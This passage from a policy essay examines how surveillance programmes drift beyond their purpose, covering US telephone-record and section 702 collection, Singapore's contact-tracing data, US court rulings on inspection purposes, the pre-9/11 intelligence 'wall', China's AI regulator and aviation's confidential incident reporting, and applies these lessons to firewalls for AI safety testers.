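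The records arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect in only one case. Basaaly Moalin of San Diego had sent money to the Somali armed group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the collection had been unlawful and that officials' public statements about its importance to the case did not match the classified record.

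Supporters also said the programme could have prevented the attacks of 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from. The Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies for records of calls to it without collecting everyone's records. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and did not tell the FBI. The case is therefore better evidence of barriers between intelligence officers and criminal investigators than of a shortage of records.

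Rachel Brand, the other dissenter, thought the Board was using the wrong test. She thought the programme's main value was having the records ready if a large plot came to light, when speed could be critical. Her argument resembles the case for insurance, so seven years without such a plot don't refute it. But a government could defend almost any database in the same way. Brand's case would be stronger if the speed had mattered at least once. The Board found four urgent cases in which the NSA had quickly passed numbers to the FBI, but the numbers didn't help to disrupt an attack in any of them.

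### A smaller programme and an expiry date

In May 2015 another federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not allow bulk collection. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA now had to name a specific target and get court approval, and could collect records up to two steps of contact from that target. In 2018 it still collected about 434 million call records from only 11 targets, though that figure includes many duplicates.

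The companies also sent records that the NSA had no right to receive. In 2018 the agency began deleting everything it had collected under the scheme, and in early 2019 it shut the scheme down. The Oversight Board reported in February 2020 that the scheme had cost about $100 million over four years. The NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from the records, and only two contained information the FBI did not already have. The FBI looked into a person after receiving one of these reports but dropped the matter, and the other report led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

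The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the power permanent, in case it became useful again. The two chambers could not agree on terms, and section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. Except in investigations already under way, the FBI went back to the older law, which covered four kinds of business. Section 215 lapsed even though its opponents had never assembled a majority to abolish it, because the expiry date meant that its supporters needed a majority to keep it.

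### Foreigners' messages and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, has a much better record of finding threats. It lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad and obtain the contents of their messages from American companies. The surveillance court approves the rules for up to a year at a time and does not review each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

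The Oversight Board reviewed section 702 in July 2014, six months after its report on the telephone records. It found the core of the programme lawful and valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it, and it had revealed previously unknown people and plots. The emails that exposed Zazi came from this collection. Section 702 probably did better than the bulk telephone records because an analyst starts with a particular person and a reason to be interested. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing now relies on it. That shows how heavily the agencies use the material, but not how much of it they could have obtained in other ways.

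The dispute is about Americans who exchange messages with the targets. Their messages go into the same databases, which the FBI can search by an American's name without a warrant. Governments of both parties have argued that they collected the messages lawfully and need no further permission to look at them. Some courts have questioned this. Locke Step's newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, which favours a warrant rule, describes a 2019 appeals ruling that such a search raises a separate question under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. A judge in Brooklyn later held that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one resident's messages.

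These searches come close to function creep in the ordinary sense. Congress accepted collection without individual warrants because the targets were foreigners abroad, but the FBI came to use the results as a store of Americans' messages. Many searches also broke the rules. *FBI Section 702 query violations* puts the number of improper searches at more than 278,000 between 2020 and early 2022. The FBI had searched for racial justice protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In 2023 the Oversight Board again found the collection valuable, but its three-member majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans. President Trump removed those three members in January 2025.

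Congress had meanwhile passed a law in April 2024 that both restricted searches and widened collection, so members who wanted stricter limits on searches had to vote for broader collection as well. The law barred the FBI, with limited exceptions, from running searches solely to find evidence of a crime, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. The surveillance court has since approved a certification for drug trafficking, a new subject, as ExecutiveGov reported. The law also let the government demand help from what Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, called a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

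Reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The count may be incomplete, so the 94 per cent drop over three years may overstate how far surveillance shrank under pressure. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to software filters that let analysts narrow a broad search to one American's messages. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that analysts could do this without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian account of reporting by *Wired*, says the FBI switched off one such filter in March 2025 and restored it after changes.

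The filters fit Koops's definition well. Nobody announced a new power, and narrowing a list of results probably felt routine to an analyst. The filters also cast doubt on the official compliance figures. A government fact sheet in March claimed that 98.9 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules, which would mean about 80 improper searches out of 7,413. But unlogged searches are missing from both the audit and the annual count, as Laperruque argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026). The court's opinion might show how large the gap is. The government was legally required to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but had published neither by late October.

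Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 under the automatic repeal described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The day before, the House had rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. But collection continues because the law lets the agencies rely on the court's last annual approval until it runs out in March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

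Some senators hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but by 18 November the negotiators had not decided whether to do so. Civil liberties groups objected that this would deny Congress a separate vote on a warrant rule. The rule they want would protect only Americans, not foreigners who use American services.

### Total Information Awareness

Research from a surveillance programme can continue after public opposition ends the programme. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a set of tools for finding terrorists by searching travel, financial, medical and other records together. Newspapers and civil liberties groups attacked it, and in 2003 Congress cut off its funding. But a classified part of the budget let some of the research continue for use against foreigners. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that two of the main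 components had moved to a research unit at the NSA under new names. The project's privacy protection research apparently did not move with them.

### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Police in Singapore obtained data that people had given for their own safety. The government launched TraceTogether as an app in March 2020 and later added a portable token. Both used Bluetooth to record nearby devices. The records stayed on the device for 25 days, and users who caught Covid-19 uploaded them so that health officials could warn their contacts. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing.

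On 4 January 2021 a junior minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, a general law that lets them demand evidence for a criminal investigation. They had already done so in a murder case. Nearly 80 per cent of residents had signed up by then. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the assurance, said he had not thought of the code at the time. If so, nobody decided to widen the system's purpose, because the police had the power from the start and his assurance was already wrong when he gave it.

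The government could have kept its word by exempting the data from the code. Instead, parliament passed a law in February that let the police use the data for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Anyone who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. One can reasonably defend such exceptions, since few parents of a kidnapped child would want the police to ignore a record of who had been nearby. The law also gave the police less access than the code had, but people had joined in 2020 on the understanding that the police would have none.

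In 2021 the government made TraceTogether compulsory for entering many public places, so many users soon had no choice about staying. The sign-up figures therefore cannot be used to measure how much trust the government lost by breaking its promise. The government deleted the identifiable data in early 2023, except for the records connected with the murder case.

### Do people change what they read?

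The Oversight Board expected bulk collection to have a "chilling effect", meaning that people would avoid lawful activities for fear of being watched. It gave the example of journalists' sources but had no measurements. Snowden's disclosures let researchers look for the effect, because millions of people learned on a known date that the NSA might be watching them.

Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by about 20 per cent after June 2013, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop.

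Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches instead. In work first released in 2014, they followed 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each was to get a user into trouble with the American government. After the disclosures, searches for the riskiest terms fell by roughly two points on Google's 100-point popularity index. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms the raters considered personally sensitive.

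The two results agree, but neither study can rule out other causes. Interest in terrorism follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the drop Penney found may be a return to normal. His counts also cover readers worldwide and cannot show who stopped reading or why. Google's index measures a term's popularity relative to other searches, not the number of people who typed it. Marthews and Tucker also had no unaffected country for comparison, because every country heard about the disclosures at once.

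The studies also measure what happened after people learned about surveillance. The NSA's programme can hardly have deterred anyone from reading about al-Qaeda while it was secret. A government could see this as a reason for secrecy, but secrecy also kept the interpretation of "relevant" from being challenged for seven years.

### Why some limits held

Critics usually blame function creep on secrecy, broad wording, stored data and the lack of an expiry date. The programmes described here give some support to each explanation, but they are notorious cases, and people seldom write about systems that kept to their purpose. Comparing similar systems also helps to test these explanations.

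Two Australian apps allow a comparison between a legal ban on other uses of data and a government promise. The national tracing app, COVIDSafe, worked much like TraceTogether. Within weeks of its launch in April 2020, parliament made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to use the data for anything except contact tracing. No police force is known to have used it. The state of Western Australia ran a separate app for checking in to shops and restaurants, and its government made a similar promise without changing the law. Police obtained check-in records for two investigations, and in June 2021 the state had to pass a law to stop them. The comparison is imperfect because COVIDSafe found very few contacts that health officials had missed, so its data may have been of little use to police as well.

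Some systems hold little data that the police could request. The contact-tracing system built by Apple and Google, which many European countries adopted, kept the record of encounters on each user's phone and created no central file. A central file can also become more revealing over time as analysis improves. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a letter in which the civil liberties groups opposing the renewal of section 702 warn that AI makes it cheaper and easier to compile and analyse Americans' data. Stored conversations with a chatbot would give a later investigator far more information than a list of telephone calls, because they record what people said.

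Openness helped opponents challenge surveillance. Congress ended bulk collection two years after Snowden revealed it, and Singapore changed its law within a month of the minister's answer in parliament. Openness was less effective against Total Information Awareness, because Congress stopped the public programme but left a secret budget available.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. Section 215 lapsed after the NSA had already abandoned its telephone programme, so hardly anyone in government lost a power they were using. The agencies use section 702 every day, and when it lapsed they could continue collecting for another nine months. A legislature that wanted an expiry date to have more force could require collection to stop on the day the law expires.

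## What separation means, and where the law draws the line

Bans, deletion rules and expiry dates limit what a government may do with information it holds. A government can also separate the officials who study a danger from those who watch and punish people. A firewall here is a rule or structure that stops a safety body's information or staff from moving to an enforcer or an intelligence agency.

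### Five kinds of separation

A safety body can be separate from the police or the intelligence services in five ways, and it may be separate in some of these ways but not others.

**Separate organisations** have their own heads and budgets, so nobody can order the testers to drop their work and help with an investigation. CAISI has this protection from the NSA and the FBI. It has less protection from the export-control bureau that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, because both answer to the Commerce Secretary.

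**Separate staffing** keeps people from carrying names and habits from one job to the other. CAISI is weaker on this measure because it works with the intelligence agencies on evaluations.

**Separate purposes** keep a safety test from turning into a search for evidence. If the tester in the pathogen case wanted to convict whoever asked the question, they would also save the account name and proof that nobody had altered the file.

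**Separate information flows** keep records inside the safety body. Singapore's contact-tracing scheme had its own purpose and its own health staff, but the police could still demand the data.

**Separate legal consequences** limit what anyone can do with information that gets out. The US Customs Service, itself a law enforcement agency, once tested employees for drugs before promoting them to sensitive posts. An employee who tested positive could lose the promotion, but prosecutors could not use the result without the employee's consent. Those employees had better protection from prosecution than users of Singapore's app. But a rule about evidence does little to restrain an intelligence agency that never intends to go to court.

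### Housing inspectors and junkyard police

American courts have focused mostly on the purpose of a search. Under the Fourth Amendment, the police normally need a warrant to search private property. To get one, they must show a judge "probable cause", meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime in that particular place. A safety inspector can rarely meet this standard, because nobody knows which flat has dangerous wiring until someone looks.

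The U.S. Supreme Court settled how to treat such inspectors in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). In November 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit heard that a tenant was living in ground-floor premises not meant for housing. The tenant refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court ruled that he could insist on a warrant but made the warrant easier to get. Inspectors could justify one by the type of building, the time since the last visit or the condition of the whole area. One reason for the lower standard was that the inspections were not aimed at finding evidence of crime. Officials could still act without a warrant in emergencies, such as an outbreak that called for quarantine. In 1978 the Court also required a warrant or its equivalent for federal workplace safety inspections.

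The ruling gave safety officials easier access because they were not doing police work. Later cases addressed what happens when officials do both safety work and police work.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a warrantless inspection carried out by police. Five plainclothes officers from a car-crime unit had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers copied serial numbers, found that some of the parts were stolen and arrested him. The Court reasoned that owners in "closely regulated" industries expect less privacy, so a state may inspect their businesses without a warrant if it has a substantial interest in doing so, the inspections are necessary, and the law limits their time, place and scope. The majority saw no constitutional problem in using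 police officers as inspectors, partly because many states can't afford separate ones.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Burger had admitted to breaking every rule the inspectors could enforce when he said he had no licence and no records, so the rest of the search could only uncover crimes. The officers even copied the serial numbers of a wheelchair and a walking frame, which have nothing to do with regulating car parts. Brennan seems right about what the officers were doing, and New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution. But the point about cost is fair, and it applies to AI, where few people in any government can test a frontier model.

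Thirteen years later the Court looked more closely at purpose. In 1998, the Indianapolis police set up six roadblocks, stopped 1,161 cars and walked a drug-sniffing dog around each car. They made 104 arrests, 55 of them for drug crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) held the roadblocks unconstitutional because their primary purpose was ordinary crime control. The Court had allowed a roadblock for drunk drivers in 1990 because drunk drivers are an immediate danger to others on the road. It ruled against the Indianapolis roadblocks even though they produced one drug arrest for every 21 cars, about three times the arrest rate at the drunk-driving roadblock.

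The majority added that the gravity of a threat does not by itself determine which methods the police may use. It would almost certainly have accepted a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. The police could still act on any crime they came across during a lawful safety stop.

### The hospital that called the prosecutor

In 1988 staff at the public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, noticed an apparent rise in cocaine use among pregnant patients. From April 1989 they tested the urine of women they suspected and referred those who tested positive for counselling. Cocaine use did not seem to fall. A nurse then heard on the news that police in another city were arresting pregnant users for child abuse, and the hospital's lawyer wrote to the local prosecutor to ask how the hospital could help.

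The prosecutor assembled a task force of hospital staff, police and social services, which produced a 12-page policy. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) describes it. Staff would test any patient who met one of nine criteria and keep a "chain of custody", a record of everyone who handled a sample, so that the result could be used as evidence in court. At first the police arrested women promptly after a single positive test. From 1990 a woman could avoid arrest by accepting treatment and staying off the drug. The policy set out which crime to charge at each stage of pregnancy and required the police to ask each woman they arrested who had supplied her. Apart from addiction treatment, it changed nothing about the medical care of mothers or babies. Police and prosecutors attended the treatment team's meetings and could read the nurse's files on the women who had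 tested positive.

The hospital and the police were still separate organisations with separate staff. This did not help the patients, because the organisations now had a common purpose and shared information freely, and a medical test could lead to a prison sentence.

Ten of the women sued, and the Court ruled for them by six votes to three. It held that the tests were unreasonable searches unless the women had consented, and it sent the question of consent back to a lower court. The city argued that it only wanted to protect mothers and children. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that this might have been the ultimate goal, but found that the immediate purpose was to collect evidence for the police, who would use threats to push women into treatment. Nearly all police work serves some wider good, so a court that considered only ultimate goals could excuse almost any search. The ruling left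 ordinary reporting duties in place, so a doctor who comes across a gunshot wound or signs of child abuse during treatment may still have to report it. The hospital's tests were different because the hospital set out to obtain evidence from its own patients.

Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result because the police had been so closely involved, but he thought the distinction was unsound. He pointed out that the immediate purpose of almost every search is to find evidence, and that the Court's earlier cases had all depended on the ultimate goal. He also warned that a harsher scheme might replace one that gave women second and third chances. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, noted that the hospital had begun testing before the police were involved and that the results helped doctors care for mothers and babies. Of 253 women who tested positive, the police arrested 30, and prosecutors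 pursued only two.

Scalia's figures suggest that the officials mostly wanted the women to get treatment. But they threatened many more women than they arrested, since everyone who tested positive received a letter from the prosecutor's office. The threat of arrest also gave drug users a reason to avoid doctors. The first three of the nine criteria for testing were absent, late or incomplete prenatal care, so a woman who stayed away because she feared arrest gave the hospital grounds to test her when she arrived to give birth. The Court recognised that breaches of confidence can deter patients from seeking care, but it did not estimate how many had stayed away in Charleston.

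### Hotel registers and renamed purposes

Private companies hold many of the records that interest the police, and the last of the five cases concerned hotel guest registers. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a hotel must have the chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. Otherwise the police could use inspections as a pretext to harass hotels and their guests. The city could solve the problem by issuing a simple written demand that the hotel was free to contest.

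The majority also said that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, read this as apparently narrowing the exception the police had relied on in Brooklyn. AI developers would be hard to add to the list while the United States has no licensing scheme for them. However, a guest gains little from the ruling, because the right to object belonged to the hotel. A hotel that wants to help the police can hand over its register, and an AI company can likewise hand over its records unless it has become an agent of the state.

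All these tests of purpose share a weakness, which is that an agency may be able to pass them by disguising its aim. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out in his Indianapolis dissent that the same roadblocks might have been lawful if the police had given a different reason for them. The majority left open whether officers could run a licence check with a drug search as its secondary aim. Indianapolis lost partly because it was open about looking for drugs, and had even put up signs announcing a narcotics checkpoint. With better legal advice, the Charleston hospital could have left the police procedures out of its policy, kept the prosecutor away from its meetings and passed on results under the child-abuse reporting law, and many of the same women might still have been arrested.

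Judges can look beyond a programme's stated purpose, as they did in Charleston, by asking who attends the meetings, who receives the results and what the staff write down. These facts are harder to disguise than a purpose. A rule that forbids testers to record users' names is therefore safer than one that lets them record names only for safety purposes.

### Purpose limits in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids them to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes, a rule known as "purpose limitation". Whether a new use is compatible depends partly on how closely it relates to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person concerned. For example, a company that kept conversations to test its safeguards could hardly justify selling them to a health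 insurer.

Purpose limitation is much weaker against the state. EU countries can pass laws that override it for policing or national security, if the laws are necessary and proportionate. The main benefit of purpose limitation here is that a legislature has to authorise the new use openly, though Singapore's parliament did so only after the police had used contact-tracing data.

The EU's Court of Justice has set a firmer limit for telephone records. In 2022, it ruled that a state may not store everyone's records for national security and then let the police search them for other crimes, however serious. Graham Dwyer, an Irishman convicted of murder, brought the case, but Irish courts still upheld his conviction.

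The EU's AI Act leaves a gap for intelligence agencies because it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. For example, the Act bans the police from using AI that builds a face-recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. An intelligence service that did so exclusively for national security would fall outside the ban, though national law and human rights law would still apply. If the service later shared the system with the police, the Act would cover that use, but the protection would depend on somebody finding out that the system had been shared.

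### The wall before 11 September

Opponents of firewalls usually begin with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, rules known as "the wall" kept FBI intelligence agents apart from the agents and prosecutors who built criminal cases.

The wall began as a response to abuses. Grewe (2004), in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, recounts how the FBI ran covert operations against domestic organisations and dissidents from 1956 to 1971. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, also had it spy on politicians he wanted to discredit. In 1978 Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents. These wiretaps followed different rules from criminal ones, and officials worried that prosecutors would use them to avoid seeking ordinary warrants. Judges and the Justice Department therefore read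 the law as allowing these wiretaps only when their "primary purpose" was to gather intelligence.

The barrier grew in the 1990s. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors closely about Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and government lawyers feared that this would lead judges to reject wiretaps or evidence. A senior FBI official warned agents that unapproved contact with prosecutors was a "career stopper". Richard Scruggs, who ran the Justice Department's intelligence office, made the first known proposal to divide agents within the FBI. The attorney general, Janet Reno, issued formal procedures in July 1995. According to a 9/11 Commission passage quoted by National Review, they required agents to share intelligence with prosecutors but regulated how they shared it. The officials who drafted the procedures had refused to make Scruggs's office the gatekeeper, but the Commission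 found that the office took on the role anyway and that much less information reached prosecutors.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*, the wall kept intelligence about al-Qaeda from FBI officials working on criminal cases such as the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in 2000. In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom it wanted to question about that bombing, was in the United States. An agent on the Cole case asked to join the search, but an analyst at headquarters told him he couldn't because he was a criminal investigator. He replied in an angry email that someday someone would die. The FBI gave the search to an intelligence agent who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead, and he had not found Mihdhar before the attacks. The Commission believed that the FBI could have detained Mihdhar and another hijacker, Nawaf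 al-Hazmi, and that this might have derailed the plot.

John Ashcroft, Reno's successor, told the Commission that the wall was the greatest structural obstacle to preventing the attacks, as OODA Loop reported. He blamed a memorandum written under President Clinton. Taylor replied in *9/11*, a magazine column, that the wall's foundations were older. Ashcroft's deputy had also reaffirmed the 1995 procedures five weeks before the attacks.

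Grewe's study, as quoted in beSpacific's *Newly-declassified Report for 9/11 Commission Focused on Agency Info Sharing*, instead blamed that summer's failures on people who did not understand that the barriers "did not apply to the facts at hand". The 1995 procedures did not cover information from the CIA or the NSA. The Commission likewise found that the NSA had cleared its information about Mihdhar for the Cole agent, who could have looked for Mihdhar under the case the agent already had. Secrecy News (2009), a newsletter on government secrecy, inferred that if the law was not the problem, changing it might not be the solution.

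This reply is a better defence of the rules' wording than of the wall itself. Officials knew that sharing too much could end a career. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 wiretap applications, some of which misdescribed the separation between the two sides, and the surveillance court barred one FBI agent from appearing before it. Sharing too little carried no comparable risk, so cautious people shared less than the rules allowed. Privacy advocates probably added to the pressure. Secrecy News admitted that it was among those who had accused the court of approving everything put before it. Anyone who designs a firewall should expect mistakes of this kind and weigh the deaths they may cause against the firewall's benefits. But better training and clearer rules might have prevented the mistake in August 2001 without removing the limits on prosecutors.

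Congress removed most of the wall. The Patriot Act of October 2001 required only that intelligence be a "significant purpose" of a wiretap, and later laws ordered agencies to exchange information about terrorist threats. Most experts thought that agencies would not change their practices without new statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information*. The surveillance court tried to keep some limits on prosecutors, but a special review court, hearing its first case, overruled it in November 2002. The government could now seek an intelligence wiretap mainly to prosecute a foreign spy or terrorist, as long as collecting evidence of past crimes was not its only aim. The review judges cited the test from the Indianapolis roadblock case, which had stopped the police from searching for drugs, and reasoned that protecting the country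 from foreign terrorists was not ordinary crime control.

### China's combined regulator

China has gone much further in joining these functions. The Cyberspace Administration of China is both the main regulator of public AI services and the main internet censor. It shares staff and offices with a Communist Party body. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register the service. Rules from 2023 also require companies to act against users who break the law, to keep records of these cases and to report them to the authorities. The police belong to a separate ministry, but that ministry helps write many of the rules.

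A national standard that took effect in November 2025 combines safety testing with political control. It lists 31 risks, and the first group includes promoting terrorism, inciting subversion and damaging the country's image. Developers must write a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. An engineer who raises the refusal rate may be making the model less useful to terrorists, less likely to criticise the government, or both.

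Since September 2025, labelling rules have required companies to mark AI-generated content, which helps people recognise fakes. A company may supply an unmarked picture or video to a user who asks for one, but it must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The administration also enforces its rules. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025, it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 items of content. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added provisions on AI risk monitoring and raised the maximum fines.

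In December 2025 the administration published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, with comments due in January 2026. Companies would have to watch for signs of distress, and have a person take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user spoke of suicide. Many parents elsewhere would welcome such a rule, but the same draft would also ban content that harms national security. The official who checks how a company handles distressed users could also check what those users say about the government.

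The Chinese system has the advantage that its regulator can require testing before release and quickly take a dangerous service offline, while British and American testers depend on voluntary access. These are powers over companies, and the EU AI Office has similar ones without being a censor. Combining safety testing with censorship may also make developers less honest in their testing, because a record of a safety failure could give the censor evidence of a political offence.

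### When information should cross a firewall

Suppose a government tester is studying anonymised conversations and reads one in which a user plans to release a pathogen at a railway station on Friday. The tester should tell the police at once, and the developer should give the police the user's name. If the user only asked detailed questions about growing the pathogen, the tester should report the weakness in the model and leave the user anonymous.

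Many real cases will fall between these two. The court cases and the history of the wall suggest five conditions for letting information about a person across:

1. It points to a specific and serious danger to someone's life. The chance that it might be useful to an investigation is not enough.
2. The safety staff came across it in their own work, and the police did not choose the tests or ask them to look for it.
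3. The government published the rule before people handed over their information.
4. Someone independent of both bodies approves the transfer, or reviews it within days if there was no time to ask.
5. The safety body passes on only what the danger requires, and the police cannot use it to pursue lesser offences.

When a case meets these conditions, staff should be required to share the information. They also need a lawyer they can reach at any hour, and protection if they make an honest mistake in sharing or withholding it. Otherwise they may act like the analyst who kept the Cole agent out of the search for Mihdhar.

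The fifth condition is stricter than American law, which lets the police act on any crime they discover during a lawful safety stop. The condition will sometimes protect a thief or a drug dealer. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes accept a similar drawback when they shield pilots who admit mistakes. Without the condition, every emergency would give the police a chance to look for unrelated crimes, and so a motive to declare more emergencies.

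## Confidential reporting and independent investigation

A firewall can only protect information that a safety body already has, and the people who know most about a mistake are usually those who made it. They have good reason to keep quiet if the body they report to can fine them or take away their licence. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports of air-safety incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law. The increase is too large to be explained by more errors alone, though some of it may have come from another part of the law, which made it an offence not to report.

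Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, studied drug errors in American hospitals in the 1990s. She expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer errors, but they had recorded more. She concluded that nurses in those teams were less afraid to admit their mistakes. Her study covered only eight hospital units, but it suggests that comparing AI companies by the number of incidents they disclose can mislead, because a company that discloses few may be careful or may be leaving incidents unreported.

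### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the country's confidential reporting system to this failure to share information.

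The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes them, opened a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else, and that August it agreed to let NASA, the space agency, collect and analyse the reports. NASA understood aircraft and had no power over anyone's licence. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

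1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened on a form. One strip of the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff screen the form for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, an analyst may contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
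4. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the story.
5. NASA quickly passes urgent hazards to the FAA, and publishes its wider findings for the whole industry.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way, for example from radar. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent the report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years.

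A federal regulation backs up these promises by prohibiting the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. NASA also bars the system's analysts and managers from working for the FAA or the airlines. The system therefore has all five kinds of separation, and the FAA reports no breach of confidentiality while NASA has run it.

### Did it make flying safer?

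Boldmethod, a flight-training company, estimates that NASA's reporting system has received more than 1.5 million reports in total, and in recent years it has received roughly 100,000 annually. It is much harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. American airlines have become far safer since the 1970s, but nobody can credit the reporting system alone, because airlines also acquired better engines, simulators and collision warnings over the same period, and the TWA crash prompted the FAA to require ground-proximity alarms in airliners.

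The reports are also a biased sample. Ready For Takeoff's *Get Out of Jail Free*, an episode of a pilots' podcast, notes that NASA cautions against using them for statistics because the reporters select themselves. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and suspects that radar caught it will file promptly to protect their licence, while a mechanic whose slip went unnoticed has less to gain from filing. A rise in one kind of report may therefore mean only that more people feared a penalty. The bias does less harm for finding hazards, since one clear account of a misleading chart can be enough to get it corrected.

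Someone still has to act on the reports. In November 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, an American captain complained to NASA that the aircraft's flight manual was badly inadequate. The 737 MAX stayed in service until a second crash killed 157 people the following March. On the whole, there is strong evidence that people report more when they are protected, but the evidence that their reports save lives consists mostly of individual cases in which somebody fixed a hazard.

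### Investigators who cannot punish

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examines the wreckage after a crash and questions people who may not want to talk. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write a rule. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports on the cause in lawsuits for damages, but lets them use facts that its investigators gathered.

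Others can ignore an investigator's advice if it has no power to enforce it. The NTSB first called for automatic systems to stop trains before a collision in about 1970. Congress made them compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. An AI investigator without powers could face similar delays, so it would need a regulator alongside it that could turn its recommendations into orders.

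Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident inquiry and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Under the annex, countries should keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings unless a competent authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

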